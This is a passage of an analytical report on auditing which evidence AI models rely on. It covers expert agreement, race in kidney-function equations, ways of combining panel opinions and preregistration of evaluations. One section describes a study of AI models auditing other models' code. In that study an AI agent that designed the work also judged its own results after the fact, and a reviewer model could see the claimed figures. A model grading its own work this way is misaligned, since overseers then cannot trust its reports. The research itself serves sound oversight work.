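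The templates could also support input tests, because each program can calculate the correct answer for new numbers. Reducing the number of balls from 9 to 8 should change the answer from 108 to 96 Hz, and changing the manufacturer should leave it at 108 Hz. These expected changes are more precise than those in the constructed sepsis table, where the experts had to use judgment to set the minimum effect of a higher lactate value. *ENGTRACE* doesn't run this test. It generates 15 versions of each problem but draws a new set of numbers for each, rather than varying one input at a time.

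A specification can also list what an answer has to mention. Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSec-RAN*, tested a language model that advises analysts about attacks on mobile networks. The model received a question and seven facts about the situation, but not the recorded network traffic. The researchers wrote two lists for each scenario:

- Must mention: short concepts that a complete answer should include, such as the type of attack or the relevant section of a technical standard.
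- Must not mention: particular numbers and log entries from the recorded traffic. The model shouldn't have seen them, so their appearance would suggest that test data had leaked.

A language model then judged the answers, including how many of the required concepts each one mentioned. The researchers left this concept score out of the overall score because the lists varied in length and detail. They weighted correctness at 0.5, avoiding unsupported claims at 0.3 and practical usefulness at 0.2, so an answer could score well overall while omitting required concepts.

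The forbidden list is a sensible way to catch leaked data, but it catches only data the model mentions. Checking whether a leaked number influenced the advice would require a swap test.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards regulate an AI system's inputs and operating conditions mainly to make sure the system can handle them. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, when the system can't cope with a situation such as low sun shining into a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers are meant to use it alongside the other two.

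*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the material from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for an AI system:

- what the system has to do
- the safety requirements assigned to it
- definitions of its input space
- the safety properties it should have
- safety analyses
- weaknesses found during operation

The input space is the range of inputs the system has to handle. For a bearing monitor, it might include shaft speeds from 20 to 40 Hz and loads up to some maximum. It does not specify whether the diagnosis should depend on the rate of the knocks or on a vibration unique to one bearing.

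Performance targets don't specify which evidence a system should use either. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into targets such as error rates. A bearing monitor that recognized individual bearings instead of signs of damage could meet both the input definition and an error target if it were tested on bearings it had seen in training.

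In aviation, the equivalent of the input space is part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining this domain by the parameters of the data instead of by scenarios, the usual approach for self-driving cars. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, gives guidance in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) on machine learning systems that assist people or make decisions under human oversight, with particular emphasis on how people and these systems work together.

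Published descriptions of the road and aviation documents do not mention any requirement to state which inputs an output should depend on, but developers could still include such a statement. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 already derive requirements from safety properties and safety analyses, so a manufacturer could require that a diagnosis not depend on the identity of the bearing. An assessor would then have a reason to reject test results from bearings whose recordings were also used in training.

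## How far do experts agree on the right evidence?

Two experts can write different specifications for the same task, so a model may comply with one and violate the other. Researchers usually measure agreement between experts by having them mark the same document separately and then calculating kappa.

Suppose two lawyers each mark 200 words in a 1,000-word statement of facts, and 80 of those words are the same:

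| | Lawyer B marks the word | Lawyer B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A marks the word | 80 | 120 |
| Lawyer A doesn't | 120 | 680 |

They agree on 80 + 680 = 760 words, so their raw agreement is 0.76. That sounds high, but most of it comes from words that neither lawyer marked. Two people who each marked a random 20% of the words would both mark 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) and both skip 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

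kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

The lawyers have 80 marked words in common. They would have about 40 in common if they marked at random and 200 if they marked identically, so they are a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Two lawyers and 40 human rights cases

Real lawyers do about as well as the two in this example. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called RaVE from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Two specialists in human rights law, one of them a former case lawyer at the Court, read the facts of 40 cases, knowing which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had invoked. For each of the 76 pairs of a case and an article, they predicted whether the Court would find a violation and highlighted the facts that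 supported their prediction. They had already practiced on ten other cases and helped to refine the instructions.

Their kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, with a mean of 0.24, and was above 0.4 for only 13 of the 76 pairs. The average case had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked 485 and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both lawyers marked about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked at random. The difference in length explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would have been about 0.85 if the shorter marking had fallen entirely inside the longer one.

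Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes of such disagreement into six groups:

- Genuine ambiguity: the law allows more than one argument for the same outcome.
- Unclear text: Court staff write the statement of facts, and some statements are repetitive or overloaded with detail.
- Missing context: the experts don't know enough about the legal claim.
- Subjectivity: the experts differ in training, experience and opinions.
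- Noise: an expert marks carelessly, or the software gets in the way.
- Change over time: an expert's habits change, or the case law does.

They then compared the average kappa for pairs with and without certain features that might indicate some of these causes.

| Feature | Mean kappa with it | Mean kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omits the claim | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| The claim concerns the right to a fair trial | 0.15 | 0.26 |
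| The Court's judges disagreed about the outcome | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| The Court listed the case as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The top two rows both concern missing context. The lawyers said they needed to know which claims were secondary, but the database tends to omit secondary claims. The right to a fair trial has many parts, and nobody had told the lawyers which part the applicant had invoked. Xu and colleagues conclude that missing legal context was the main cause of disagreement. Agreement was also somewhat lower in cases with more paragraphs.

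This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly by giving the lawyers the missing information and having them mark the cases again. Secondary claims may also have fewer relevant facts in the text, which would make them harder to mark whatever the lawyers knew.

The third row shows the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a question that divided the judges may have become settled law by the time the lawyers read the case. But the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023, which left little time for the law to settle.

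Agreement between experts also limits how closely a model can be expected to match either of them. Xu and colleagues used an attribution method to find the words that most influenced six models' predictions of violations. The kappa between these words and the lawyers' choices was about 0.12 for one lawyer and 0.09 for the other. The two lawyers' kappa with each other was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models that also received the text of the article predicted outcomes better, but the words that influenced them most matched the lawyers' no more closely.

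### Marking evidence and judging evidence

Experts usually agree much more when they judge evidence they are shown. Agreement among the five reviewers in the diagnostic audit by Liao and colleagues was 0.82. In the 2026 human rights study by Namazov and colleagues, the second lawyer often found the first lawyer's passages sufficient. The two lawyers didn't both mark passages in the same cases, however, so the study provides no newer figure to compare with RaVE's.

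Some high agreement figures don't measure how far experts agree with one another. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports kappas of 0.70 to 0.93 for judgments of 300 medical answers, but these compare GPT-5's judgments with the clinicians' final verdicts, after adjudication had removed any differences between the clinicians.

Experts may agree more when judging selected passages than when marking their own because judging is easier. Suppose a lawsuit had three adjournments, each long enough to show unreasonable delay. One lawyer marks only the first and another marks only the second. Their kappa is below zero, yet each would accept the other's passage if asked whether it supported a violation. An auditor who used only one lawyer's marks would wrongly fail a model that relied on the other adjournment. But anchoring can also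 make experts agree too readily on evidence somebody else selected.

Another explanation is that marking words requires finer distinctions. Divide the 1,000-word statement above into 25 paragraphs of 40 words. The lawyers' 80 shared words could arise in two very different ways:

- Both lawyers mark 25 words in each of the same eight paragraphs, with 10 words in common each time. Their kappa for words is 0.25, but their kappa for paragraphs is 1.
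- Each lawyer marks five whole paragraphs, and they have two in common. Their kappa is 0.25 for words and 0.25 for paragraphs.

In the first case, the lawyers agree about the facts and differ only on where to start and stop highlighting. In the second, they disagree about which facts matter. RaVE's instructions probably added some harmless disagreement, because when a statement repeated a fact, the lawyers generally had to mark only one mention and could choose different ones. Xu and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could recalculate agreement by paragraph and see how much disagreement remains.

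The tasks also differ in ways that make kappas hard to compare. In the 2026 study of medical answers, GPT-5 and the clinicians agreed 89.7% of the time on one judgment and 85.3% on another, but the kappas were almost the same (0.698 and 0.705). Chance agreement works out to about 66% for the first judgment and 50% for the second. High chance agreement also lowered the engineers' kappa for ENGTRACE's problem templates. Judging doesn't guarantee agreement, since the annotators who checked the scoring of sepsis explanations for Havaldar and colleagues agreed only modestly.

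A better experiment would have the same lawyers mark a set of cases, wait a few weeks, and then judge each other's marks. If they accepted most of the marks, the low kappa would reflect a choice between several good sets of evidence. Rejecting them would mean the lawyers disagreed about the law or the facts, which changing the units would not resolve.

### Whose reasons count?

Disagreement matters more when it follows social groups, because a panel drawn from one group may then write a specification that another group would reject. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) looked for this kind of disagreement among 744 people recruited online in six groups: younger and older Black, Latino and white annotators. The participants judged whether product and film reviews were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that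 supported their answers.

People who choose different answers naturally mark different words, so the researchers compared only the 522 of the 1,243 items on which all six groups chose the same answer. The groups still marked different words. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others, especially on reviews, while white annotators' marks were on average closest to everyone else's.

Jakobsen and colleagues also used attribution methods to find which words mattered to 16 language models, all small by current standards, and compared those words with the ones the annotators had marked. On the reviews, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones in each ethnic group, with one exception among white annotators. They found no large differences on the common-sense questions. Larger models were generally more accurate but matched the annotators' marks less well.

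The differences between people are more convincing than the results for models. The study measured overlap with an F1 score, which doesn't correct for chance. The two lawyers in the worked example would score 80/200 = 0.40. People marked about 30% of the words, so a model that picked 30% at random would score about 0.30 against them. The 16 models averaged 0.29 with one of the attribution methods, which is about the same as random picking.

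The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, but some of it could reflect how many words each group marked. The researchers had the model mark as many words as the group did on average, so a group that marked 33% of the words would score 0.05 higher by chance than one that marked 28%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have removed most of this difference.

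Each group also had only one annotator per item, so the study can't compare differences between groups with differences within them. The participants were members of the public judging everyday texts. Physicians share years of training, which might shrink such differences, though they may also share blind spots.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and specialists appraised research papers on microbes and cancer, and found no significant evidence that any model matched particular specialists. GPT-5 gave stable answers in 92.3% of repeated runs, but on several questions it alternated between the experts' consensus and the answer of the one expert who disagreed. An auditor's result could therefore depend on which answer came up if they ran the model only once.

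### Race in kidney-function equations

Experts can accept the same data and still disagree about whether an input is legitimate. A long dispute about kidney tests is a good example. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are filtering poorly. Physicians estimate the filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex. In US studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured filtration rate, so the standard 2009 equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. A 2021 equation leaves race out. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the two equations are

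2009 estimate = 141 · (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 · 0.9929^age · (1.159 if Black)

2021 estimate = 142 · (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 · 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 62 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't (in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size). The 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases. A rate below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the Black patient could be diagnosed under the new equation but not the old one.

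The American Society of Nephrology acknowledged that medical students and other trainees led the campaign for change (ASN, 2021). In 2020 the society and the National Kidney Foundation formed a task force. Its members included kidney specialists, pharmacists, geneticists, biostatisticians and laboratory specialists, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* adds that patients took part and that the task force heard testimony from patients, trainees and members of the public.

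The task force worked for ten months. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, describe how it identified 26 ways to estimate the filtration rate and reduced them to five by consensus. It then compared these on six criteria:

- whether laboratories could run the test in a standardized way
- how easily hospitals could adopt the method
- how diverse the study participants were
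- how well the estimates matched measured filtration rates
- the consequences for care, population statistics and research
- how well the method served patients

Accuracy was therefore only one criterion. The task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately, and that physicians make more use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function.

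The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. The old equation typically overestimated the filtration rate by 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the gap between the groups grew from about 3 to more than 7. But the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate rose from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and fell from 89.5% to 86.5% for others, so the gap on this measure shrank.

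Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, is a detailed critic of the decision. By the projections he cites, the new equation removes the diagnosis from 5.51 million people who aren't Black and moves another 4.59 million to a less severe stage. It makes 434,000 previously undiagnosed Black adults eligible for treatment and moves 584,000 others to a more severe stage. He answers the main arguments for removing race one by one:

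- Race is a social category, not a biological one. Williams replies that a predictor doesn't have to be biological to improve an estimate.
- Race is poorly defined. He cites studies in which patients' own descriptions nearly always matched their records.
- Nobody has explained the difference in creatinine. He attributes it to greater average muscle mass, citing a French study in which scans of muscle accounted for nearly all of the difference. The study was small, and earlier research that estimated muscle mass electrically had found that a difference remained.
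- The correction denies treatment to Black patients. He replies that people with the same creatinine level don't necessarily have the same kidney function.

Williams is right that a social category can predict a medical measurement. This answers people who doubt that race is predictive, but many opponents of the correction object to using race even if it is. His reply about treatment is only partly convincing. By his own figures, the old equation overestimated kidney function more in Black patients than in others, which would have delayed some of their diagnoses.

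Other expert bodies decided differently on much of the same evidence. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine kept the 2009 equation but omitted the correction for Black patients, because fewer Black people live in European countries. In the US data, the 2009 equation without the correction underestimated Black participants' filtration rate by 7.1, about twice as much as the 2021 equation did. However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, found that dropping the correction did not significantly reduce accuracy in Black participants, and that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black participants than in white ones.

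Measuring cystatin C has done more to resolve the dispute than the arguments about race. NephJC's *Time for some new Equations* describes a study in which leaving race out made creatinine estimates less accurate but made no difference to estimates from cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled validations of equations that use both substances. The average error was the same for Black and other participants, although the estimate for Black participants was imprecise. When experts disagree about whether a specification should permit a proxy, they can therefore look for a direct measurement that makes the proxy unnecessary.

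### Turning several opinions into one specification

An audit needs a rule for combining the experts' opinions. The simplest is to have them discuss each input until they agree, as the reviewers in the diagnostic audit did. This gives every input a single role and every test a clear verdict. But it also hides how much the experts disagreed about a role, and a senior physician may persuade the others by rank. If each expert wrote down their answers before the discussion, there would be a record of the disagreement.

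The Delphi method reduces the influence of rank. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. The organizer sets a threshold for consensus in advance, such as 80% agreement. Some experts may still move toward the majority view without being convinced. If the experts never reach the threshold on an input, the specification has no agreed role for it, so an auditor can record that a model uses it but can't call this a violation.

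Voting is quicker, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. The two lawyers in the worked example marked 320 words in total, 80 of which both marked. A specification that permitted everything either of them marked would allow four times as much text as one that permitted only what both marked. Roelofs and colleagues used the broader rule, counting a road user as relevant if it received just one vote. For prohibited inputs, including every expert's choices makes the specification stricter instead.

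Experts can also keep separate specifications, as the software by Havaldar and colleagues allows. The audit then produces one verdict for each specification. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a developer could publish only the most favorable verdict unless the auditor has to report them all.

### Scoring against a panel's spread of answers

Medical educators have a way to use disagreement instead of eliminating it. In the Script Concordance Test, a student reads a short case, considers a possible diagnosis or treatment, and learns a new fact. The student then chooses a number from −2 to +2 for how the fact changes the diagnosis or treatment under consideration. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain how to score the answer. A panel of experienced physicians takes the same test individually, and

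credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Here is a constructed question. A patient is in pain two days after a hip replacement, and the physician is considering sepsis. The new fact is a heart rate of 115. Fifteen panel members answer as follows:

| Effect on the likelihood of sepsis | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much lower) | 0 | 0 |
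| −1 (lower) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (no change) | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| +1 (higher) | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| +2 (much higher) | 3 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

A student who thinks that pain explains the fast heart rate gets half the credit, because four physicians on the panel thought so too, while one who answers −1 gets nothing. The panel members would average only 0.74 on this question, so an examiner should compare a student's total score with the panel's scores, not with 100%.

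The votes also convert easily into a row of a reference specification. Most of the panel expected a higher risk, some expected no change, and nobody expected a lower risk. That supports the heart-rate row in the constructed sepsis table, which allows a rise in risk but doesn't require one.

Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 panel members, and at least 15 for important exams. They consider questions with moderate disagreement useful because these distinguish experienced physicians from beginners, but treat questions with very wide disagreement as noise. Large panels are expensive, and *ER-Reason* (2025), which tests language models on emergency medicine, used three physicians. Under the usual formula, if three panel members give three different answers, each answer gets full credit, so a model that picks one of the five possible answers at random would average 0.6 on that question.

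Language models did worse on this test than on ordinary medical exams. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, who gave ten models 750 questions from ten collections. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but not senior residents or fully qualified physicians. They chose −2 and +2 too often, and they often treated a new fact as relevant when it should have changed nothing.

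Models that write out their reasoning were not consistently better. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored 63.6% and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%. All these models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) has since included the public questions in a set of 30 benchmarks and tested 61 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

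The test measures only how a model answers when asked how a fact should change a diagnosis. A swap test could present the same case with a heart rate of 80 and then 115, and check whether the model's own risk estimate changes as the panel expects.

### One panel, several verdicts

Whether a model passes can depend on how the experts' opinions are combined. Suppose three of five experts would prohibit the hospital ward code in the sepsis specification and two would permit it. A test then shows that changing the code moves the predicted risk by four percentage points.

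| Method | Role of the ward code | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | Depends on who persuades whom | Violation or no violation |
| Delphi with an 80% threshold | None, unless somebody changes sides | Unresolved |
| Majority vote | Prohibited | Violation |
| Prohibit if any expert does | Prohibited | Violation |
| Prohibit only if all experts do | Permitted | No violation |
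| Separate specifications | Different for each expert | Violation under three of the five |
| Credit based on the panel's votes | Both, with different credit | Partial credit of 2/3 |

If all five experts had prohibited the ward code, the model would have failed under every method. An audit report should therefore list the experts' votes next to each verdict, so that a hospital can see whether the model broke a unanimous rule or one that passed by a single vote.

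## Does freezing the specification prevent post hoc rationalization?

Post hoc rationalization means deciding that the evidence behind a result was acceptable only after seeing the result, or changing the standard to fit it. Freezing a specification makes this harder, but a dated list of required and prohibited inputs blocks only some of the ways people can excuse a bad result.

### Three ways to excuse a bad result

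Suppose again that changing the ward code moves the sepsis model's predicted risk by four percentage points, when the constructed specification allows half a point. The model could still pass in three ways:

- Someone changes the standard. The developer persuades the auditor that the ward code should have been permitted, or that the tolerance should have been five points.
- Experts judge the evidence kindly because they know the answer was right. Physicians review a patient who did develop sepsis, see that the model gave a warning, and conclude that the ward was a sensible thing to consider.
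- The auditor picks the most favorable test. Swapping the codes of two similar surgical wards may barely move the risk, while swapping intensive care for maternity moves it by four points. The auditor reports only the surgical wards.

None of this requires dishonesty, because each step can seem reasonable to someone who has already seen the result.

A frozen specification prevents quiet changes to the standard, because the developer has to request them openly.

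Freezing the specification only partly protects against lenient judgments. Experts who assigned the roles before the model ran can't have been influenced by its answers. But somebody has to judge unlisted inputs and unexpected combinations of findings afterwards, and the same bias can affect those judgments. The experts may also know the correct answers to the test cases. For example, one lawyer marked passages in human rights cases after learning that the Court had found a violation.

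A list of roles does not restrict the choice of test. Attribution methods can rank the same evidence differently, and deletion and swap tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a model violates the specification and each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing the violation. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real tests of the same model would tend to miss the same violations, so the figure would be lower, but an auditor who could choose among the results would still miss more violations than one who had to name a test beforehand.

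### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest experience with registering plans in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

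The drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But this was a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, and ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

Registering a plan also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the paper against it. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. They found 58 with discrepancies that needed correcting, such as missing outcomes or outcomes the researchers had added without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Any editor or reviewer could have looked up the plans, but evidently few had compared them with the papers.

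The best evidence on kind judgments is an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991). They asked 112 anesthesiologists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The care was the same in both versions, so the difference came from knowing the outcome.

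Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a large project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others. This is encouraging, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

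All these comparisons are indirect. A drug trial takes years, so its researchers usually can't see the results before they register. An auditor can run a model in minutes, look at the output and then write the plan. Whether a patient had a heart attack is also a more definite question than whether a ward code is acceptable evidence. The anesthesiologists judged other physicians after an injury, which may differ from judging a model after a correct answer.

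Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show physicians a patient's record and the inputs that most influenced a model's prediction, tell half of them that the prediction was right and half that it was wrong, and ask whether the inputs were acceptable. If the first group approved the inputs more often, knowing the outcome would be the cause. Detecting a difference between 50% and 65% approval would take about 170 independent judgments in each group. A third group, which assigned roles to the inputs before seeing any prediction, would show which of the other two groups had shifted its judgments.

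### Judging an AI auditor after the fact

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) contains a good example of a judgment that is hard to trust because of its timing. The paper measures how well language models find faults in other models' work. Claude, an AI agent, designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and registered nearly all of them in advance.

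In the main study, one model wrote short programs and others audited them. The researchers counted a program as defective if it passed the tests its author had seen but failed a hidden set. After 20 readings by three families of auditors, no auditor had raised a serious objection to 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models then judged whether the written instructions for each task determined what the program should do. For 44 of the 57, they concluded that the instructions did not.

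If this conclusion is right, the auditors are not to blame, since they could hardly have spotted a departure from instructions that were unclear on the matter. But one of the two judges was the agent that had designed the studies and knew the hypotheses, and the new labels reversed an earlier classification of the same programs. The conclusion may still be right, because other researchers had independently named 12 of the benchmark's tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Of these, 11 had defective programs, and the two judges had called 9 of the 11 unsettled. Dong labels the finding post hoc, so readers can discount it.

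Hiding results from a judge is also hard. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report in the project, and its instructions always began with the claimed result. To test what difference this made, Dong repeated one review with the figures removed from the instructions. But two of the files listed for the reviewer to read contained the same figures, so it could still find the result. That review raised six substantial problems that six earlier rounds had missed, but it was a single uncontrolled attempt, and an ordinary seventh round might have found them too.

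### How much the choice of test matters

Experiments on language models involve many choices that seem minor, such as how to word a prompt or treat unusual answers. Vaccaro demonstrated the combined influence of these choices using the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. The simulation tested language models under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, outlier rule, and the distance and presentation of the irrelevant number.

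Some combinations showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these conclusions. By picking the combinations that agreed, they could even have reported anchoring in three models from different families, which would have seemed like a robust result. An auditor who tests a model's use of evidence makes most of the same choices.

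The rule for counting results can reverse a finding. Dong compared the project's usual auditor with a stronger model made by the same company as the model that wrote the programs. The registered plan counted a defective program as caught only if the auditor raised an objection serious enough to block it. By that rule, the usual auditor caught 33 of the 110 defective programs and the stronger model caught 4. When Dong counted any objection in the same recorded answers, the usual auditor caught 38 and the stronger model caught 65.

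Under the looser rule, the stronger model also flagged 34.0% of correct programs, up from 3.3%. Either rule would be reasonable, but the plan had fixed one of them, so Dong reported the first result as the main finding and the second as exploratory.

Fixed thresholds also kept the researchers from claiming too much. Under the plan, they could say that repeated readings had reached a plateau only if the eighth reading added less than 1 percentage point to the share of defects caught. It added 1.93 points, so they reported diminishing returns instead. Five of the project's registered hypotheses failed under the criteria set for them in advance.

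### Preregistration in AI evaluation

Preregistration is still unusual in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues don't require it, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. They argue that preregistration lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation devised after seeing the data. On the whole they recommend it, while acknowledging that researchers who have tried it report more stress and longer projects.

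*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database that combines information on AI benchmarks and results. Its field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Preregistrations may still exist, because the database draws mostly on published records about benchmarks and deliberately leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also empty for every benchmark, although many clearly are maintained.

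The test settings missing from the database matter more for audits, because without them a reader can't check whether the tester followed the registered plan. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 95.6% lacked the limit on output length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published results. The outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' reports included none.

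In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a step-by-step protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. They point out that developers have a strong incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well. Leading developers publish reports with new models but say very little in them about why they chose their tests, or whether they ran others and left them out.

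The protocol has six phases, summarized in *PREP-Eval v1.0*. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and submit a project plan to a time-stamped repository. They then collect data, analyze it and draw conclusions. Their final report must explain every departure from the plan.

Carro and colleagues are stricter about disclosing changes than about freezing the specification. In their procedure, evaluators run pilot tests after registration and may adjust the protocol if these reveal problems. Evaluators may also adjust the analysis plan, which the paper describes as "not carved in stone", after a first look at the full data. This flexibility makes sense for exploring what a new system can do, but it is risky for an audit. An auditor who sees that the ward code changes the predicted risk by four points could switch to a more lenient test and explain the switch in the final report.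 A hospital that read only the verdict would miss the switch, though a careful reader of the report would notice it.

Official guidance takes a similar approach. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides these practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on that draft and tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything. They may still refine prompts and scoring rules between runs, as long as they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

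The network's guidance mainly covers capability tests, where changing a prompt may be the only way to find out the most a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which are closer to an audit of the evidence a model uses. An auditor looking for a prohibited influence has less need to improve the test while running it, and more reason to distrust a change that makes the influence disappear from the results.

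A developer can also influence the choice of test by choosing the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They want auditors to set their own criteria instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and to be free to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. Adjusting the scope seems to conflict with freezing the specification, but an auditor can do both by reporting the frozen tests in full and listing later tests separately.

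### Objections to preregistering AI experiments

Vaccaro proposes a registration form for experiments on AI agents. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, how they will treat refusals and malformed answers, and the analysis. Vaccaro then answers six objections, four of which matter most for audits.

One objection is that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts a result can run another. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Vaccaro is right about the need, but low cost also makes it easier to run the experiment first and register it afterwards, so a registration proves less here than it does for a drug trial.

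Another objection is that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Researchers are therefore asked on the form to state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced their hypotheses, and to confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about both. The statements still help, because a false one clearly breaks the rules, whereas not mentioning earlier attempts is common practice.

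Critics also say that any single registered version of an experiment is arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions and a rule for combining them, such as reporting the worst case. This works well for prohibited inputs. An auditor could register three tests for use of the ward code and fail the model if any of them shows a violation. Using more tests raises the rate of false alarms, however. If each test wrongly fails a compliant model 5% of the time and the tests err independently, a compliant model will fail at least one of the three 14% of the time.

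Publishing the code is not enough, contrary to the fourth objection. Others can rerun it to confirm that the reported test gives the reported number, but rerunning it won't show them the tests that the auditor tried and left out.

### Registering before the next model exists

One way to stop researchers from secretly running a model before they register a plan is to have them register the plan for a model they can't yet run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for research that uses language models to label data. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Under the proposed protocol, researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released.

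The eligibility rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. They can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and should cover what happens if a company introduces a new model family. The plan should also state how many unusable answers justify abandoning a model and waiting for the next one. Otherwise, researchers could reject models until one gave the result they wanted.

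They tested the idea on two tasks in which the correct result was known:

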